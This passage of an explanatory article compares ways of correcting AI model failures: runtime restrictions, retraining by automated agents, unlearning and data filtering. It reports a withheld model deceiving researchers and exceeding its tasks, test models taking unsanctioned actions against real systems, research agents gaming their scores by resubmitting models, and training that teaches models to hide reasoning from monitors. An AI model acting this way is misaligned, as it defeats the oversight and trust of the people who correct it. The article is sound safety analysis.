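| Original model | 83.2% | – | 78% | – |
| Best older unlearning method | 44.1% | 78.3% | 25% | 71% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 10% | 24% |

The older method lost nearly all its effect, even though nobody was trying to undo it. REX kept most of its effect, but it had the advantage that its removable experts stay attached during this later training, where they can absorb dangerous knowledge. The developer removes them afterwards. An outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the result is better evidence that REX survives the developer's own further training than that it survives tampering.

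### Training away bad behaviour

Filtering and removable parts limit what a model knows. To correct a behaviour such as deception, developers normally train the finished model further, which has traditionally taken researchers a lot of time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They tested the agents on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open-weight models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

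Five agents worked on each failure at once and could see one another's results. An agent would read the research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and submit it for scoring, then try again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues scored each safety test by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

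Raising a score from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The researchers took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

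The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent had only one test to improve, its results did not generalise.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and each agent score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

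The repairs were far from complete. In two runs aimed at sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. A developer with that result would still need to monitor the model or warn its users.

In a further experiment that was closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score in a behavioural audit to 65 percent with only 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally safe in general.

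All of this depends on having a good test. Chen and colleagues point out that no good test exists for new or rare failures, and that failures that appear only after days of work are slow to measure. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

### Six ways to compare them

| | Restriction around the model | Further training | Filtering or removable parts |
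|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Fast for a prompt, days or weeks for a classifier | Days or weeks if a good test exists | Usually has to wait for the next model; REX is an exception |
| Reach beyond known failures | Cases that resemble the written rules | Can spread to new situations, for better or worse | Anything that depends on the missing knowledge |
| Cost per use | A little on every request | None | None |
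| Harm to legitimate users | Wrongful refusals, which the developer can lift for vetted users | Any loss of ability affects everyone | Filtering affects everyone; removable parts can stay on for vetted users |
| Reversibility | Immediate | The developer can return to the old weights | Filtering needs a new training run; the developer can restore a removed part it has kept |
| Survival if the weights leave | None | Weak | Better, but outsiders can teach or supply what is missing |

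Retraining is not always slower than a restriction. Anthropic took about two weeks to review, repair and test Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, while Sonnet 5 retrained a model's behaviour in less than three days. But retraining may also change a model in unintended ways, so the developer has to repeat the model's other tests before release. Chen and colleagues had to check for this in the Opus experiment, because reducing one failure can make another worse.

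Retraining is cheaper than a restriction at large scale if the developer can drop the restriction afterwards. If retraining costs *T* and the restriction adds *c* to each request, retraining becomes cheaper after *T* / *c* requests. For example, if retraining costs $2 million and the restriction adds a hundredth of a cent per request, the restriction is cheaper for the first 20 billion requests, which a service with 500 million requests a day would handle in 40 days. For a danger like biological weapons, the developer would keep a restriction such as a classifier even after retraining, and so pay for both.

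A restriction's harm to users is also easier to see than harm from retraining. People complain when a classifier blocks their work, as they did with Fable 5, and the developer can count the blocks. If retraining makes a model slightly worse at organic chemistry, people may not notice for months.

### Models that anyone can download

Developers can't enforce restrictions on open-weight models, because people who download the weights can run them without the developer's safeguards. Developers also can't recall copies once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a capability that one company restricts may soon be freely available in an open model.

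The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to deal with a dangerous skill before release, and should test the model as an attacker would use it, after fine-tuning and with outside information supplied. A low score on the unmodified model is poor evidence of safety, since the score rebounded from 44.1 to 78.3 percent with the older unlearning method. If tampering easily restores the skill, the remaining option is to keep the weights private.

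Filtering would also limit the damage if someone stole a closed model's weights.

### Why restrictions were not enough for GPT-6.1 Astra

The other hard limit is that a detector has no boundary to learn when a failure is diffuse. OpenAI seems to have faced this problem in September 2026.

OpenAI had already tightened its requirements over the summer. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it, as the company explained when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

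The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

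These accounts don't give a reason for rejecting a restricted release, but the failures suggest one. A model can deceive people about any subject, so OpenAI had no class of requests to block or send elsewhere. Requiring human approval for each action would have limited the overstepping, but the model's main expected improvement was in working without human help. Monitoring, a lighter form of supervision, was poorly suited to GPT-6 Astra, which deceived its testers and which OpenAI had just found harder to monitor than its predecessor.

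GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unclear how much the model improved or how much of the improvement came from retraining. Still, the low rate suggests that OpenAI's delay did not have to be long. Withholding a model for a few weeks may be less burdensome than building restrictions around a fault with no clear boundaries.

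### Whether patches delay the real repair

Critics of restrictions worry that a patch removes the pressure to find the cause. Anthropic's record gives them some support. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but they were still present when the isolation failed.

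Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, or about one in five. The cybersecurity safeguards were off, so Fable's users would probably have seen far fewer such actions.

A patch can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to a blog post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone undetected for eleven months. If the underlying model has no safeguard of its own, it is exposed to misuse for as long as such a gap lasts.

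Defenders of restrictions reply that no training method is reliable enough to use on its own. The results so far support this. The automated researchers left most of the sycophancy in place, models trained on filtered data can still use information they are given, and ordinary fine-tuning reversed the effects of the best older unlearning method. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers rely more on measures applied after training because they can implement and assess these more dependably.

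Having AI agents do more of the repair may not be enough to make a model safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research produces results that are hard to check. The agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and the developer would then release an unsafe model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing failures that have good tests.

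The companies also disagree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

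Testing each new model both with and without its patches is a fairly simple way to tell whether they are hiding a decline. For example, the share of harmless responses on claude.ai was almost the same for Fable 5 (99.54 percent) and its successor, Fable 5.1 (99.53 percent). Without the system prompt, it fell from 96.94 to 94.67 percent. Anthropic published this modest drop, but a developer that tested only the finished product would have missed it. After several such drops in a row, the product's safety would depend more and more on the prompt.

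### What kept the risk low

An outside review of Anthropic suggests that neither restrictions nor training was the main source of safety in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably lacked the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, and because severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests. It also argued that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent the worst outcomes, although Anthropic was less sure of this for misalignment that it didn't know about.

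In October, the evaluation group METR assessed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

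METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic allowed its publication despite having reason to prefer a more favorable verdict.

Limited capability is a temporary protection, since each new model is meant to be more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much fuller access to company data, again found that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Automating research is a different ability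 from acting covertly, though progress in one probably brings progress in the other. As this protection weakens, safety will depend more on restrictions and training, and METR was not convinced that either was ready.

### A guide to the decision

The choice between restricting a model and retraining it depends mostly on whether a detector can tell cases where the failure occurs from cases where it doesn't, how much harm a single miss could do, and who controls the weights.

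| Situation | What to do first | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is limited to certain requests or actions, and the developer hosts the model | Restrict those cases | Retrain if wrongful blocks stay costly or attackers keep getting through |
| A new failure is already harming users | Restrict at once, even too broadly | Look for the cause in parallel, and test each new version with the restriction off |
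| The failure can appear in any task, but good tests exist | Retrain, and check the result on tests that the training never used | Keep monitoring, because the repair will probably be partial |
| The failure can appear in any task, has no good test and does little harm each time | Release to a limited group and monitor closely | Build a test from the cases that turn up, then retrain |
| The failure can appear in any task and one case could be disastrous | Withhold the model and retrain | Release it only once it behaves acceptably without the restrictions |
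| Some customers need a skill that is dangerous in other hands | Restrict it and vet those customers | Move the skill into a removable part if the method works at full scale |
| The developer plans to publish the weights | Filter or remove the dangerous knowledge, then test whether tampering restores it | Keep the weights private if it does |
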